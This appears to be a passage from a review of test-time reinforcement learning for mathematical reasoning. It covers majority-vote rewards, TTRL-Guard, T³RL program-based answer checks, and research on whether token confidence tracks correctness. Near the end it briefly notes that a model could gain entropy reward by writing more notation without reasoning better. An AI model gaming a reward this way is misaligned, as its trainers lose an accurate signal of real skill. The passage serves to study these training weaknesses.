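Lin and colleagues use the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer changes between training steps, as a warning sign. It typically rises early in training, then falls before accuracy drops. Measuring it requires no labels, but it also falls when the votes settle on the correct answer, so a fall is not evidence of bias.

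Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes to training:

- It reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing.
- During this phase, it also gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the samples.
- Once a contested problem has settled on one answer, it skips most further updates on it.

TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy over four mathematics sets from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. On MATH-500, the share of problems on which Llama's accuracy dropped markedly fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, while the share it learned to solve rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. TTRL-Guard therefore mainly protects answers the model already had. Lin and colleagues expect it to work best when initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and warn that each dataset may need its own settings.

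### Checking answers with tools

None of these remedies can correct a bias, and bias is common on difficult problems. Liao and colleagues found that false majorities, where the most common answer is wrong, become much more frequent as questions get harder. In their tests, the most common of 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was wrong on 35.0% of MATH-500, 50.6% of AMC and 80.8% of AIME 2024.

The T³RL method adds evidence from outside the model's votes. For each sampled answer, another language model turns the calculation into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the answer, that answer counts as five votes instead of one.

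Suppose that 29 of 64 samples give the leading wrong answer and 22 give the correct one, and that each sample counts as five votes if it passes the check and one if it fails. If 11 of the correct samples and 6 of the wrong ones pass, the correct answer wins 66 to 53. If 10 of the wrong ones pass instead, the wrong answer wins 69 to 66. The check must therefore pass correct answers more often than wrong ones, by a large enough margin to overcome the false majority. In practice, a small checking model judged 73.2% of answers correctly. Giving extra votes to answers that passed worked better than discarding all those that failed.

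The table gives accuracy in percent with TTRL and with T³RL, again on the questions used for training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |

Across the five models tested, the average gain over TTRL was 2.3 points. The check changed the majority answer on only 5.4% of AIME problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 12.9% of MATH-500 problems, so it evidently left most false majorities in place. A misreading of the question can carry over into the program, which then confirms the wrong answer.

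The check adds relatively little computation if it allows voting over fewer samples. T³RL reached 20.0% on AIME with 16 samples per question and used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL did with 64.

A more reliable tool made a larger difference on logic puzzles about two characters who each always tell the truth or always lie. The checking model translated each solution into logical constraints for a solver program. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of the puzzles without adaptation, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T³RL.

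### When confidence tracks correctness

The entropy reward has a similar weakness, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) measured when lower entropy goes with progress towards the correct answer. They interrupted each chain of reasoning at several points and sampled completions to estimate the probability of each possible final answer. Along each chain, they correlated the entropy of these probabilities with −log p(a*), where a* is the correct answer. A positive correlation means the correct answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls. The table compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K and the harder algebra problems of MATH.

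| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Instruction tuning made confidence more informative for all five models. On MATH, only the larger tuned models had a clearly positive correlation. Even a small DeepSeek model trained specifically for such reasoning problems had a correlation of −0.77 on MATH, compared with 0.80 on GSM8K, so difficulty is probably not the only factor.

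These correlations concern uncertainty about the final answer, whereas RENT rewards certainty about each token. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether token-level confidence identifies the questions a model tends to answer correctly, and whether it distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

A confidence measure can separate correct from incorrect answers across questions without separating them within any one question. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once, and its confidence is always 1 on the easy question and 0 on the hard one. If each correct answer is paired with each incorrect one, the correct answer has higher confidence in 81% of pairs and equal confidence in 18%. But all ten answers to the same question have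 the same confidence, so confidence can't be used to tell which of them are correct.

Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of confidence on five models, using questions from AIME and GPQA. All four measures were better at identifying easy questions than at telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question. At distinguishing answers, negative entropy performed at or below chance for both Qwen3 models and the larger Gemma 4 model. Every measure was close to chance for GPT-OSS-20B, and the measures did comparatively well only for the smaller Gemma 4 model.

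This finding is a problem for the entropy reward because GRPO subtracts the average reward for each question. That removes information about the question's difficulty, which confidence indicates best, and leaves the weaker signal about which answer to the question is correct. The finding also means that a correlation between confidence and accuracy over a whole benchmark, such as the one Prabhudesai and colleagues report, is not enough to justify the reward. However, Zhou and colleagues did not train models with an entropy reward, and they studied different models from those that RENT improved.

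Confidence also depends on the kind of text. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols and formatting had higher average confidence than ordinary words. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by writing more notation without reasoning better.

Information about correctness was concentrated near the end of an answer, as Prabhudesai and colleagues had also found, while information about difficulty appeared early. Zhou and colleagues therefore used early confidence to decide how many answers to sample and late confidence to weight the votes. Although confidence was a poor guide to which answer was correct, this method raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and used 82.4% fewer tokens than voting over 256 answers.

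### Hard questions and shifted questions

A question can be hard without being unusual. AIME problems are difficult, but their wording and subject matter resemble the competition problems on which developers train mathematics models. Some of the test problems may have been in the training data, a risk Wang and colleagues also mention. A misspelt GSM8K question, by contrast, is an easy problem in an unusual form.

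The experiments with the two rewards provide little direct evidence about distribution shift, because none of them compares altered questions with the originals. The closest case is a mathematics model answering science questions. With TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA while gaining more than 27 points on each mathematics set. With the entropy reward, its instruction-tuned version rose from 22.5% to 40.0%, but the format reward alone raised it to 34.0%.

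The format gains may come from adaptation to distribution shift. A base model's training data rarely includes prompts that call for a short solution with a marked final answer. Like the missing punctuation in *NoiseQA*, this mismatch affects every question in the same way, which would explain why training on 30 AIME problems helped so much on MATH-500.

Other shifts could undermine the vote. A larger vote can compensate for typing errors if they make a model's answers more varied without changing the most common one. But if a speech recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the model may solve the wrong problem correctly in all 64 samples. The vote is then unanimous, the entropy is low, and a Python program confirms the wrong answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also expect that confidence may stop tracking correctness on unfamiliar inputs, but their main experiments do not test this.

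A direct test would apply both rewards to GSM8K questions with typing errors, regional dialect or speech recognition errors, and to the original questions as a control. If accuracy rose equally on both versions, the gain would come from better formatting or general reasoning. A larger gain on the altered questions would show that the model had adapted to the shift.
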